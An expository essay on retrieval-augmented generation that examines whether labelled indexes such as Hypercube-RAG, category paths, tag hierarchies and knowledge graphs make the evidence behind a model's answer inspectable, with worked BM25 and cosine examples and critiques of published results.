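# Whether labelled indexes make the evidence behind a language model's retrieved answer inspectable

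## How a retrieved answer is produced and what there is to inspect

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component first fetches passages from a collection of documents, and the model then writes its answer from the question and those passages. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) reports that search engines, virtual assistants and question-answering tools for company documents now work this way.

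A model that answers from its training alone sometimes invents facts, and it has no access to private records or to anything newer than its training data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) eases both problems. It also lets the system show the user a source beside the answer, which Jurafsky and Martin (*Speech and Language Processing*, 2026) expect to help people trust a correct answer or catch a wrong one. How much this helps depends on how the system found the source and what the model did with it. Some systems file documents under readable labels, such as places and events, and can list the labels that a question matched. Most compare long lists of unnamed numbers instead. Researchers disagree about whether readable labels make the evidence behind an answer easier to inspect.

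### From question to answer

Jurafsky and Martin use the question "What year was the premiere of The Magic Flute?" as an example. Long before any question arrives, the system cuts the documents in its collection into passages, because a short passage is easier to match to a narrow question than a whole article. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. The system then builds an index, a data structure that lets it find candidate passages without reading all of them.

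When the question arrives, the retriever compares it with the index and returns the passages with the highest scores. The system pastes these into a prompt, adds an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", and sends the prompt to the generator, which is the language model. The generator writes "1791", perhaps with a citation to one of the passages.

Real systems add steps. A reranker, a slower and more accurate model, may reorder the retriever's candidates before the generator receives them. In agent-based RAG, the system also decides whether to search and which collection to use.

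The generator computes its answer from the passages in the prompt and from its own parameters, the numbers set during training. The basic procedure doesn't force it to use the passages. The Magic Flute is a famous opera, so a large model would very probably produce "1791" without any passages.

### Matching by words, by labels and by embeddings

The oldest of the three ways of matching looks for passages that contain the question's words. It uses an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word, much as the index of a book lists pages. The usual scoring rule, BM25, scores a passage by adding up a contribution from each question word it contains. A word contributes more if it is rare in the collection or occurs often in the passage, although each repetition adds less than the one before. BM25 also corrects for length, so that long passages do not score well merely because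 they contain more words.

Jurafsky and Martin use a toy collection of four documents: "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?", "Sweet sorrow", "How sweet is love?" and "Nurse!". For the query "sweet love", BM25 at common settings scores them 0.185, 0.064, 0.163 and 0. The top document contains "sweet" twice and "love" once, but "love" contributes five eighths of its score because it appears in only two of the four documents, while "sweet" appears in three. Anyone with a calculator can trace the ranking back to words like this, which is why BM25 is generally considered inherently explainable, according to Saha, Majumdar and Mitra's *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022).

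Word matching fails when the asker and the writer choose different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers it, but "bad guy" and "villain" have no word in common.

A labelled index instead files each document under readable labels, grouped by kind into dimensions, and matches questions to those labels. Suppose a music archive uses the dimensions "work", "event" and "place". A passage on Mozart's last year might carry the labels "The Magic Flute", "premiere" and "Vienna". Given a question about the premiere of The Magic Flute, the software breaks it into "The Magic Flute" and "premiere" and finds the passage under both. It can then print a match record, a list of which parts of the question matched which labels of which document. *Hypercube-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation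 for Scientific Question-Answering* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Hypercube-RAG that works this way, with dimensions such as location, event and theme.

Dense retrieval matches on learned vectors. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues), and an encoder turns the question into a list of the same length. Training adjusts the encoders so that questions land close to the passages that answer them. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

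cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the dot product, the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. If a question has the embedding (3, 4) and a passage has (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A second passage with the embedding (5, 0) has a dot product of 15 with the question and a cosine of 0.6, so it ranks lower. Many systems, including that of Karpukhin and colleagues, use the dot product alone, which equals the cosine when all vectors have length 1.

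Dense retrieval can be much more accurate than BM25. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD (68.8% to 63.2%), whose question writers could see the passage and so tended to reuse its words.

Dense retrieval scores cannot be interpreted term by term, as BM25 scores can. In the example, each of the two positions contributes 12 to the dot product of 24, just as "love" and "sweet" each contributed to the BM25 score, but the positions of an embedding don't stand for anything a person can name. The library blogger aarontay argues in *Can Semantic Search be more interpretable?* that publishing the algorithm would not help, because even a leading expert who knew every detail could report only that the two vectors are close, not why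 one document ranks above another.

A system can also use more than one of the three methods. Oche and colleagues describe hybrid systems that combine BM25 with embeddings, and a labelled index can fall back on embeddings when a word in the question doesn't exactly match any label.

### Four links to check

Between a collection and a finished answer, a system with a labelled index has four links that an inspector might want to check.

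The document-to-label link connects a text to the labels the index gives it. Suppose the music archive also holds a review of the opening night of Ingmar Bergman's 1975 film of the opera, labelled "The Magic Flute" and "premiere". Both labels are plausible, but together they would match a question about the premiere of Mozart's opera to a review of the film.

The question-to-label link connects the user's wording to the labels that the software looks up. A question containing the word "premiere" is easy to match to the label "premiere". If the user asks when the opera "first opened", the software has to choose the same label. If it chooses "opening hours" instead, the search goes wrong however well the archive has labelled its documents.

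Dense retrieval has no labels, and there the encoders do the corresponding work: one translation from passage to vector, another from question to vector.

The match-to-rank link connects the matches to the order of the results. Saha and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation of a ranking might address: why a document received its score, why it ranks above another, and why the top of the list as a whole looks as it does. A count of matching labels may explain all three, unless a reranker reorders the list on other grounds.

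A highly ranked passage may not contain the answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested dense retrievers on the question of who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The retrievers scored a passage that repeated the title three times and mentioned mixed reviews above one that named the publisher, Ubisoft, between sentences about a town in Nigeria. In tests that combined several such distractions, even the best retrievers chose the passage with the answer less than 10% of the time. Fayyaz and colleagues built these pairs to mislead the retrievers, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary searches.

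Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the link between the retrieved passages and the generated answer on four question-answering datasets. On the Wikipedia-based questions, roughly one citation in seven was to a source the model had attached to an answer it already had.

Explaining one link does not necessarily explain the others. A match record can correctly show that "premiere" in the question matched "premiere" in a document, even if that document is the film review. Knowing why a passage ranked first does not show whether the generator used it. Proof that the generator took "1791" from a particular passage would not explain why the retriever chose that passage over a better one.

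### Plausible and faithful explanations

Even within a single link, an explanation can be convincing but wrong about the cause. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports the way the system arrived at its output.

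Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausible and faithful explanations with an imaginary system that highlights words in its input as the reasons for its output. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions as a result. The explanations are therefore useful, but they are not faithful, because none of the highlights shows what the system actually did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor better human performance can serve as a test of faithfulness. Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. They describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes a persuasive but false explanation for the model's actual grounds.

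Retrieval offers a less artificial case. If the top passage for the Magic Flute question states that the opera premiered in 1791, it may rank first partly because the language model inside the retriever already predicts that date, and not only because the passage gives the date of the premiere. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested retrievers on pairs of one-sentence passages about simple facts, identical except for the answer they named. It also measured how strongly each retriever's language model, with no passage to read, predicted one answer over the other. In all eight retrievers, a stronger prediction went with a larger scoring advantage for the passage that named the predicted answer, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

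The pattern was weaker but still present, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.30, when the passage containing the expected answer stated the wrong relation, as a sentence naming Washington's wife would for a question about his siblings. The Magic Flute passage may therefore rank where it does partly just because it contains "1791". The correlations are modest, and the test used template sentences and only cases where the model already leaned towards the standard answer, so they do not measure how often this effect changes an ordinary search. They are still reason enough to test the obvious explanation of a rank.

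Testing whether an explanation is faithful is hard because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. In one, called erasure, they delete the part of the input that the explanation calls decisive and check whether the output changes. Different proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to the next. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this problem as unsolved. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of seeking perfect faithfulness. They would also apply the same tests to systems whose designers call them interpretable as to explanations added later.

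### Three views of what an inspector can learn

One view is that a labelled index makes evidence inspectable by design. The user reads the same labels that the system used to find the documents, so no second model is needed to interpret the record of which labels matched. Shi and colleagues accordingly describe Hypercube-RAG as inherently explainable.

A second view is that dense retrieval can be explained about as well afterwards. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a few active features out of many, to translate embeddings into concepts with short verbal descriptions. If people can read those descriptions and use them to understand a ranking, the original vector's unnamed dimensions are no longer an obstacle.

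The third view is that neither kind of explanation shows how the model reached its answer, because both cover only the retrieved passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that a cited passage can support a statement without having helped produce it. Evidence of how the model reached its answer then has to come from the generator, whatever kind of index supplied the passages.

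## The view that a labelled index shows its evidence by construction

Unlike dense retrieval, a system that ranks documents by counting shared labels can print the labels it counted. A reader can then repeat the count, get the same order and see which label put one document above another. They can also predict that removing one matching label would lower a document's score by one.

On this view, labelled indexes are explainable by construction because the printed list of labels, if complete, faithfully explains the ranking. *Hypercube-RAG* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for its own system and gives enough detail to test it: the formulas, a worked example and extracts from the documents in that example.

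### Text cubes

Hypercube-RAG keeps its labels in a text cube, a structure based on the "data cubes" that data warehouses use to organise records. *MultiCube-RAG for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same group, illustrates the idea with product reviews. Each review has a value on four dimensions: product model, price, time and score. A shop could then find last March's two-star reviews of one model without searching any review's text.

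Researchers built text cubes for other purposes before connecting them to RAG. STREAMCUBE grouped Twitter hashtags into events by place and time, and Doc2Cube automatically sorted documents into a cube.

In the notation of Shi and colleagues, a cube with M dimensions is

C = L₁ ⊗ L₂ ⊗ … ⊗ L_M

where L₁ is the set of labels in the first dimension, L₂ the set in the second, and so on. A cell of the cube is one combination of labels, such as "Melbourne Beach", "Tropical Storm Fay" and "rainfall". It holds the ID numbers of the documents that carry all of them. A cube with six dimensions and 1,000 labels in each would have 10¹⁸ cells, nearly all of them empty, so the software stores only the labels that documents actually have. The cube is more a way to picture the index than a description of what sits in memory.

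### Building the index

Someone first has to decide which dimensions the index needs. Shi and colleagues automate most of this work in the August 2025 revision of their paper, which they first posted that May. A language model extracts the entities (names of places, people, storms, laws and so on) from the whole collection and pools them. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides them into groups of near neighbours, so countries, states and towns end up in one cluster and hours and years in another. The clusters have no names, so a language model summarises each one and merges those that overlap until a small number of dimensions remain. Finally, a language model reads every document and extracts its entities for each dimension, which serve as the document's labels.

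The dimensions vary with the collection. For articles on hurricanes, they are location, person, event, organization, theme and date. For news about ageing dams, they include dam and watershed, and for a set of scientific claims, they include pharmacology. Shi and colleagues report that the dimensions agree well with what experts in each field expect, but give no figures.

In the May version, people chose the dimensions. Shi's doctoral dissertation, *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2025), describes that earlier procedure. Software that recognises names filled the dimensions for places, dates, events, people and organisations. KeyBERT, a keyword extractor, supplied themes that are not names, such as "rainfall intensity", and people added more by hand.

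Shi also notes that dimensions people pick for one subject adapt poorly to a changed collection or a new subject. The dissertation leaves out general question sets because they would have needed several cubes. The choice of dimensions limits inspection as well as search. If an index has no dimension for the causes of damage, a reader cannot tell from its match records whether a document covers them.

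Both procedures leave most of the labelling to machine-learning models, which make mistakes. The labels that a reader sees are the ones the ranking used, but they may be wrong.

### From a question to a ranked list

When a question arrives, a language model splits it into parts and assigns each part to a dimension. Let E(q) be the set of parts and E(d) the set of labels on a document. The software looks for exact matches first and gives each document the score

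score(d, q) = Σ 1[e ∈ E(d)], summed over every e in E(q)

The term 1[e ∈ E(d)] equals 1 if the part e is among the document's labels and 0 if it isn't. The score is therefore the number of question parts that the document covers.

Exact matching fails when the wording differs slightly, for example when the question contains "rainfall" and the index has the label "Rain". In such cases, an encoder turns both phrases into embeddings, and the software accepts them as a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold, τ. This is dense retrieval on a small scale, and a reader still can't interpret the similarity score. But a reader can judge whether the two phrases belong together, which is much easier than judging why two whole passages have similar vectors.

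The threshold, τ, has to be high. When Shi and colleagues varied it, the answers improved as τ rose to 0.9. Above 0.9 they got worse, because few pairs of different phrases are that similar, so the system was doing little more than exact matching. A high threshold also suits inspection, since it should let in few far-fetched matches.

The last step decides which documents the generator receives. Irrelevant text can make its answers worse, so Hypercube-RAG gives priority to documents that cover every part of the question:

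D_return = {d ∈ D : E(q) ⊆ E(d)}

If there are none, it falls back on the documents with the "highest partial coverage", for which the paper gives this formula:

D*_return = argmax |E(d)|, over all d in D

The formula doesn't match the description, because |E(d)| counts all the labels on a document regardless of the question. Taken literally, it would rank a long article about ozone with forty labels above a short one about Tropical Storm Fay with three. Shi and colleagues presumably meant |E(q) ∩ E(d)|, the number of labels that the document shares with the question.

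Shi repeats the formula in the dissertation but adds an example that supports this reading. Documents A and B cover a place, a storm and rainfall, document C covers the storm and rainfall, and document D covers only the storm. The system returns A and B, and would return C only if A and B did not exist.

### Rainfall at Melbourne Beach

The paper's main example is the question "How much rainfall did Melbourne Beach, Florida receive from Tropical Storm Fay?" According to Shi and colleagues, the system splits it into "Melbourne Beach" (location), "Tropical Storm Fay" (event) and "rainfall" (theme), and retrieves three documents from the hurricane collection. Their record of the matches gives each document these labels, with a number after each label:

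| Dimension | Document 565 | Document 246 | Document 535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Melbourne Beach (1) | Florida (1) | Florida (1) |
| Event | Tropical Storm Fay (1) | Tropical Storm Fay (1) | – |
| Theme | Rain (5) | – | – |

A reader sees at once that only document 565 covers the place, the storm and the rain, and the extracts confirm this. Document 565, an article about the 2008 hurricane season, reports that Melbourne Beach received as much as 25.28 inches of rain. Document 246 is about erosion near the Kennedy Space Center's launch pads and mentions Fay as one of three storms that flattened the dunes there. Document 535 is about water seeping under levees and mentions Florida only because the researchers did fieldwork in the Panhandle.

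The gaps in the table are as useful as the entries. Similarity scores of, say, 0.83, 0.79 and 0.77 would put the documents in the same order, but they would not show that document 246 has nothing on rain. Shi and colleagues open their paper with a dense system that makes a related mistake on this question. It returns documents about precipitation in Florida but misses Melbourne Beach. Location labels would expose that mistake before anyone read the documents.

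Readable labels can also expose mistakes in how the system translates a question. Shi and colleagues unintentionally show this in a longer example. The question asks about rainfall in Melbourne Beach and Palm Bay, but the cells they list for it contain "Palm Beach", a different town. A reader can catch the mistake by comparing the question with the labels. If an encoder had confused the two towns, the error would have been somewhere among hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

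Labels show less about how the things they name are connected. The numbers in the table, which Shi and colleagues do not explain, appear to be counts of mentions, since the extract from document 565 contains "rain" or "rainfall" exactly five times. Three of those mentions concern Hurricane Gustav, not Fay. An article that gave only Gustav's rainfall, mentioned Fay in passing and quoted a resident of Melbourne Beach could have the same labels. To learn that 25.28 inches of rain fell on Melbourne Beach during Fay, the reader has to find the sentence that reports it.

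### Where the example departs from the method

The table is supposed to show why the system returned these documents, but it doesn't follow from the published rules.

Document 565 covers all three parts of the question. Under the coverage rule, the system should therefore return only that document, without falling back on partial matches. But Shi and colleagues describe all three documents as retrieved.

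Document 535 is the hardest to explain. Its only label in the table is "Florida", which is not one of the three parts, so its score should be zero. The language model may have produced "Florida" as a fourth part, since the word occurs in the question. But then the table should also list that label for document 565, whose text reads "Melbourne Beach, Florida", and it doesn't. Or the embedding step may have matched "Melbourne Beach" to "Florida", in which case the table shows a loose match as if it were an ordinary one. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix splits the same question in yet another way, into "Atlantic", "Tropical Storm Fay" and "rainfall", although the question doesn't contain the word "Atlantic".

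Even with "Florida" added as a fourth part, the coverage rule would not produce the table. By the printed labels, document 565 would then cover three of the four parts, document 246 two and document 535 one. Since no document would cover all four, the fallback would again return only document 565, which has the highest coverage. A simpler rule that ranks the documents by number of matches and returns the top few would produce the table exactly. The software may well work that way, but the paper states a different rule.

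The table also doesn't distinguish exact matches from embedding matches. "Rain" must have come from an embedding match, because "rainfall" has no exact counterpart in the index, according to an earlier passage. Someone with only the table would not know this, or how similar the embeddings of the two phrases were. Even the rest of the paper doesn't show whether "Florida" was an exact match or an embedding match.

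Even the role of the counts is unclear. Shi and colleagues say the score reflects how often the question's entities appear in a document, but their formula gives each entity at most one point. Document 565 scores 3 under the formula, but would score 7 if frequency counted. An article that mentioned rain ten times but never mentioned Fay or Melbourne Beach would then score higher than document 565.

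The August revision and the dissertation both print these labels and numbers. Document 565 is the right document and comes first on any of these readings, so the search itself is unaffected. The claim about explanation is weaker, because a reader who tries to repeat the calculation, as a labelled index is supposed to allow, gets a different list. It would be easy to fix the record by printing the parts of the question, marking each match as exact or approximate, and stating the rule that was applied. An embedding-based ranking has no such simple fix, so the example counts against this record more than against labelled indexes in general.

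### Answers and speed

A readable record would be of little use if the system retrieved the wrong documents. The May version and the dissertation report tests of Hypercube-RAG on three collections: 844 articles on hurricanes and 432 on geography from the website Science Daily, and 186 news articles on dam failures. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 300, 300 and 186 questions with reference answers, and people checked that the documents could answer each question. GPT-4o then answered the questions using each retrieval method. It also judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was complete.

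The table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of complete answers. The dense retrievers are e5 and NV-Embed-v2. GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 search networks of linked entities.

| Method | Hurricanes | Geography | Dams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 57.1 / 23.5 | 64.2 / 42.1 | 56.9 / 19.6 |
| BM25 | 74.3 / 60.8 | 79.7 / 70.8 | 85.7 / 75.9 |
| e5 | 78.3 / 63.9 | 81.2 / 71.2 | 88.9 / 75.5 |
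| NV-Embed-v2 | 76.9 / 59.6 | 81.9 / 72.3 | 79.4 / 73.6 |
| GraphRAG | 68.8 / 50.9 | 70.6 / 63.8 | 72.5 / 58.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 86.7 / 53.5 | 80.6 / 67.5 | 88.2 / 53.7 |
| Hypercube-RAG | 80.6 / 66.2 | 83.6 / 74.8 | 86.9 / 77.8 |

Shi's conclusion that Hypercube-RAG consistently outperforms the other methods holds for completeness but not for correctness. HippoRAG 2 scores six points higher on correctness for hurricanes, and both e5 and HippoRAG 2 score slightly higher for dams.

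The comparison with BM25 deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because BM25 is also explainable by construction and needs no language model to label anything. Hypercube-RAG's answers scored higher than BM25's for correctness, by 6.3 points on hurricanes, 3.9 on geography and 1.2 on dams. Labels are also shorter than a list of word scores, and they group the evidence by kind. Still, someone who mainly wants a traceable ranking could get one from BM25 with a modest loss of accuracy.

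These tests may overstate how well label matching works. A model that writes questions from a document is likely to reuse the document's names for places and storms, as SQuAD's question writers did, and this favours BM25. GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers, produced the answers being tested and graded them.

In the August revision, Shi and colleagues pool the three collections under the name SciDCC and add two existing benchmarks, SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and LegalBench-RAG, which tests retrieval from legal documents. Across the three datasets, they report average gains over the second-best method of 5.4% in correctness and 3.7% in completeness. They also report gains of 3.7% in F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and 3.3% in a score for similarity of meaning.

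They also tested the retriever separately. Hypercube-RAG's top three documents included 88.8% of the relevant ones on SciFact, 75.4% on LegalBench-RAG and 86.0% on SciDCC. Its average recall, the share of relevant documents it found, was 10.2% above the best rival's on LegalBench-RAG, but only 0.6% above on SciFact and 0.1% on SciDCC. Its gains in precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, varied less, at 3.9% on SciFact, 3.7% on LegalBench-RAG and 8.5% on SciDCC.

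Other methods beat Hypercube-RAG in some of these comparisons. On SciDCC, e5 found 87.1% of the relevant documents in its top three, and HippoRAG 2 answered 84.7% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for Hypercube-RAG.

Label lookup is fast. Shi and colleagues timed one retrieval from the hurricane collection, then timed it again after adding more than 10,000 articles on other topics, such as pollution and ozone holes. The times are in milliseconds.

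| Method | 844 documents | 11,539 documents |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3.2 | 51.1 |
| Hypercube-RAG | 7.1 | 22.1 |
| e5 | 37.8 | 82.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 2,403.6 | 7,490.4 |
| GraphRAG | 5,260.6 | 45,135.7 |

BM25 was fastest on the small collection and Hypercube-RAG on the large one. Shi and colleagues suggest that the search could skip most of the added articles because they had none of the labels in the index. The extra articles lowered Hypercube-RAG's score for similarity of meaning from 82.5 to 80.3, a drop of 2.2 points that the paper prints as 1.9. BM25's score fell by 0.3 points from 77.5.

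Hypercube-RAG calls a large language model to split each question, and seven milliseconds is too short to include that call. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, the follow-up system, MultiCube-RAG, took 0.33 seconds on average for retrieval and 3.37 seconds for the whole process. In the MultiCube-RAG paper, Shi and colleagues attribute the running time mainly to language-model calls.

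### The evidence for explainability

The Hypercube-RAG paper's case for explainability rests on the Melbourne Beach table. Shi and colleagues did not test the table with readers, for instance to see whether labels help them spot an unsuitable document sooner. They also did not change a label and check that the ranking moved as the record implies. If the ranking were a plain count of exact matches, this check would be certain to pass, because the arithmetic would fix the result. But in Hypercube-RAG, a language model splits the question, embeddings add matches, and the paper leaves the ranking rule unclear, so the check could fail.

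Removing the whole location dimension from the index lowered the answers' score for similarity of meaning from 76.8 to 65.9 on the geography questions and from 82.5 to 78.7 on the hurricane questions. Removing the names of people lowered the hurricane score less, to 80.2. The labels therefore affect the answers, unlike a list of keywords added to a dense retriever's results only for display. But these scores are averages over hundreds of questions, so they don't establish that the record for any single question is accurate.

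Another example in the paper shows how an explanation based on labels can mislead. The question is how likely the Climate Prediction Center, a US government forecaster, considers an above-normal, near-normal or below-normal Atlantic hurricane season. With Hypercube-RAG, the model answered 85%, 10% and 5%, the figures in document 19. With e5, it answered 10%, 20% and 70%, from document 230. With HippoRAG 2, it answered 65%, 25% and 10%, from document 583.

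The question gives no year, and the three documents contain three different seasonal outlooks. This is a more likely cause of the wrong answers than the one Shi gives in the dissertation, that the documents behind them lack the location "Atlantic" and the organisation "Climate Prediction Center". Hypercube-RAG also retrieved document 230, and the printed extract from document 583 names the Climate Prediction Center in its first sentence. Hypercube-RAG passed documents 19 and 230 to the generator together, and a list of matched labels cannot explain why the generator took its figures from one and not the other.

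MultiCube-RAG extends the approach to questions that need several searches. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a system must first identify the director. MultiCube-RAG keeps separate cubes for subjects such as cultural products, people and places. A language model writes a simpler question, chooses a cube to search, answers from the documents it finds and uses that answer to write the next question. It repeats this until it judges that it has enough evidence or reaches a set limit. Labelling 50,435 documents with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, cost about $24.

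With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, 63.2% of the system's answers on the 2WikiQA dataset exactly matched the reference, compared with 60.5% for HippoRAG 2. On HotpotQA, the system scored about the same as NV-Embed-v2 (57.5% and 57.3%), but slightly lower when the generator was Meta's Llama 3.3 (61.3% and 62.8%).

Shi and colleagues call the retrieval process "supervisable and verifiable". Their evidence is again one case study, a diagram of the cubes and dimensions that the system used at each step. Such a diagram usefully lets a reader follow a longer search, but the search also depends on more decisions by a language model, which now chooses the intermediate questions, the cubes and the stopping point. If the model names the wrong director in the first step, the second search can still match that person's name and birthplace perfectly, and every label in its match record will be correct.

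## Category paths, tag hierarchies and knowledge graphs

Hypercube-RAG's flat labels list what a document mentions, but not how those things relate to each other. Other indexes add structure. HyPE gives each document a path of categories from broad to narrow, TagRAG attaches keywords to a hierarchy of topics, and GraphRAG and HippoRAG store the relations between people, places and things as a graph. All of them use readable names, so they might be at least as easy to understand as flat labels.

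### Category paths

In generative retrieval, a small language model answers a question by writing the identifier of a document, which may be a title, a few keywords or an arbitrary number. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2024), in *Why These Documents?*, object that users can't see from an identifier why the model chose the document. For example, a search returns "Dubai" whether the question was about the city's government or its economy. HyPE, a form of generative retrieval, therefore writes a category path first, such as "Government > Government by cities", and then the identifier.

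The categories come from the top four levels of Wikipedia's category tree. These levels hold 109,993 categories, ranging from 40 broad ones such as Science to 95,240 narrow ones. For each document, an encoder shortlists the paths with the most similar embeddings, and a language model picks up to three of them. Lee and colleagues then pair each training question with the path from its document whose embedding is closest to the question's. The retriever learns from these pairs to generate the path followed by the identifier.

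At search time, the retriever writes three paths for the question. Under each path it lists 100 identifiers with scores, and a document keeps its best score:

score(d, q) = max P(d | q, pⱼ), over the paths p₁, p₂ and p₃

Here P(d | q, pⱼ) is the model's score for identifier d, given the question q and the path pⱼ.

Lee and colleagues tested HyPE on NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions in which the target is a whole Wikipedia article. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the right article came first or in the top ten, without and with category paths.

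| Identifier | First | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 62.2 → 63.6 | 78.7 → 83.5 |
| Keywords | 61.8 → 60.7 | 77.1 → 79.1 |
| Summary | 60.9 → 61.5 | 78.8 → 79.6 |
| Number | 65.3 → 64.5 | 83.5 → 84.2 |

The HyPE paper says the method consistently improves accuracy, which holds for the top ten results but not always for the first. On MS MARCO, a collection of web documents, accuracy for the first result improved by 0.3 to 1.0 points with all three identifiers tested.

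The model writes the path before the identifier, so the path, unlike an explanation added afterwards, can influence which identifier the model chooses. There is some evidence that it does, because HyPE's accuracy rose as it used more paths, up to about three. If the path had no effect on the scores, every path would produce the same list, and adding more paths would change nothing.

The model still has the question when it writes the identifier, so it may choose the identifier from the question without using the path. With titles as identifiers, it put the right article first for 62.2% of questions without any path, so it probably doesn't need the path for most of its choices. The path also doesn't restrict the search, which, as Lee and colleagues describe it, lets the model write any valid identifier, even that of a document nobody assigned the path to.

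A direct test would be to replace the path for a question about Dubai's rulers with "Economy > Economy by cities" and check whether "Dubai" still came first. Lee and colleagues report no such test. They did ask raters to compare explanations, and the raters preferred HyPE's paths to the highest-scoring BM25 words, even on how well they explained the retrieval process. But BM25's words determine its ranking, and the raters could not know whether the same was true of HyPE's paths, so they were judging what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The training also favours plausible paths, because it rewards the model for writing paths that resemble the question.

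In another test, people ranked five search results for each of 100 questions. With titles alone, they put the right article first 19.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. With category paths, they did so 24.3% of the time, and their average confidence rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, even though they still put the wrong article first about three-quarters of the time.

ReTreever, the system in *Hierarchical Retrieval at Scale* (2025), learns a tree of documents in order to retrieve well, and the branch names are people's later interpretations of what the branches are about. One branch runs from science through biology and medicine to HIV. ReTreever's branches are part of the search, whereas it is uncertain how much HyPE's names, which are fixed in advance, matter to its search.

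### Tag chains and summaries

*TagRAG* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an index designed for broad questions that no single passage answers. A language model extracts keywords from the documents and writes a short description of each. For each keyword, it then writes a chain of topics, called domain tags, that narrows from a root such as "All disciplines" to the keyword. For example, "Thirty Years' War" comes under "European history", which comes under "Historical studies". Finally, the model writes a summary of each domain tag, based on the tag's chain and the keywords attached to it.

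The tag names are readable, but the software does not search by them. It uses dense retrieval over tag summaries that a language model wrote, picking the three whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It then adds the summaries of other tags on the same chains until the prompt is full. The generator never receives the original passages. A reader can see that the generator received the summary for "European history", but not why that summary scored higher than another.

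Summaries also make it harder to check an answer. A reader who doubts one of Hypercube-RAG's labels can open the document. In TagRAG, the reader has to trace a doubtful sentence back to a summary, then to the descriptions of several keywords (about four per domain tag in the computer science collection), and then to the passages. A language model rewrote the text at every step and may have dropped or distorted something. The retrieval library, as Tao and colleagues define it, stores each tag's name, summary and embedding, with no pointer to the passages. A designer could add pointers, but they would show only which passages went into a summary, not which of them supports a particular sentence.

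Tao and colleagues measured how closely the summaries resemble the keyword descriptions below them. The average cosine similarity was 0.68 one level up, 0.58 two levels up and 0.53 three levels up, and stayed near 0.5 above that. They take this as a sign that even high-level summaries keep much of the original meaning. But a summary of many things cannot closely resemble each of them, so some decline is inevitable and a broad summary is a poor guide to any particular source.

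They also built the hierarchy for one document twice with the same settings. Of the keywords in either version, 67% appeared in both, as did 74% of the chains. Some differences were only in wording, but an inspector who rebuilt the index to check it would still get a somewhat different one.

Three language models compared TagRAG's answers with those of four other RAG systems, including GraphRAG, and preferred TagRAG's 78% of the time. They judged comprehensiveness, diversity, how well the answer helped readers form their own judgement, and overall quality, but not correctness or traceability. TagRAG won 45.5% of the overall comparisons against a much larger model that answered without documents. In one printed example, about choosing variables for a statistical model, TagRAG's winning answer is a general textbook account. The losing answer, from a plain RAG system, would be easier to check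 because it cites a wine-quality dataset from the documents.

### A two-step question over a graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. The subjects and objects are the graph's nodes, and the relations are the edges between them. TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, use the question "Did the director of Inception also direct Interstellar?" Two triples are enough to answer it:

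(Inception, directed by, Christopher Nolan)

(Interstellar, directed by, Christopher Nolan)

The software finds the two films in the graph and follows the edges from each to the same person. It puts both triples into the prompt, and the generator answers yes. The retrieved part of the graph, called a subgraph, shows the reader how the films are connected. Flat labels would show only that two documents each mention a film and Nolan, not whether he was, for example, a producer or an admirer of the film. If each triple also points to the sentence it came from, the reader can check both steps.

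LightRAG retrieves everything directly connected to the entities that match the question, while PathRAG retrieves paths between those entities. HippoRAG uses Personalized PageRank, which follows the graph's edges at random, often jumping back to the entities in the question, and scores each node by how often it is visited. Each score adds up many routes, so it is harder to explain than a single path.

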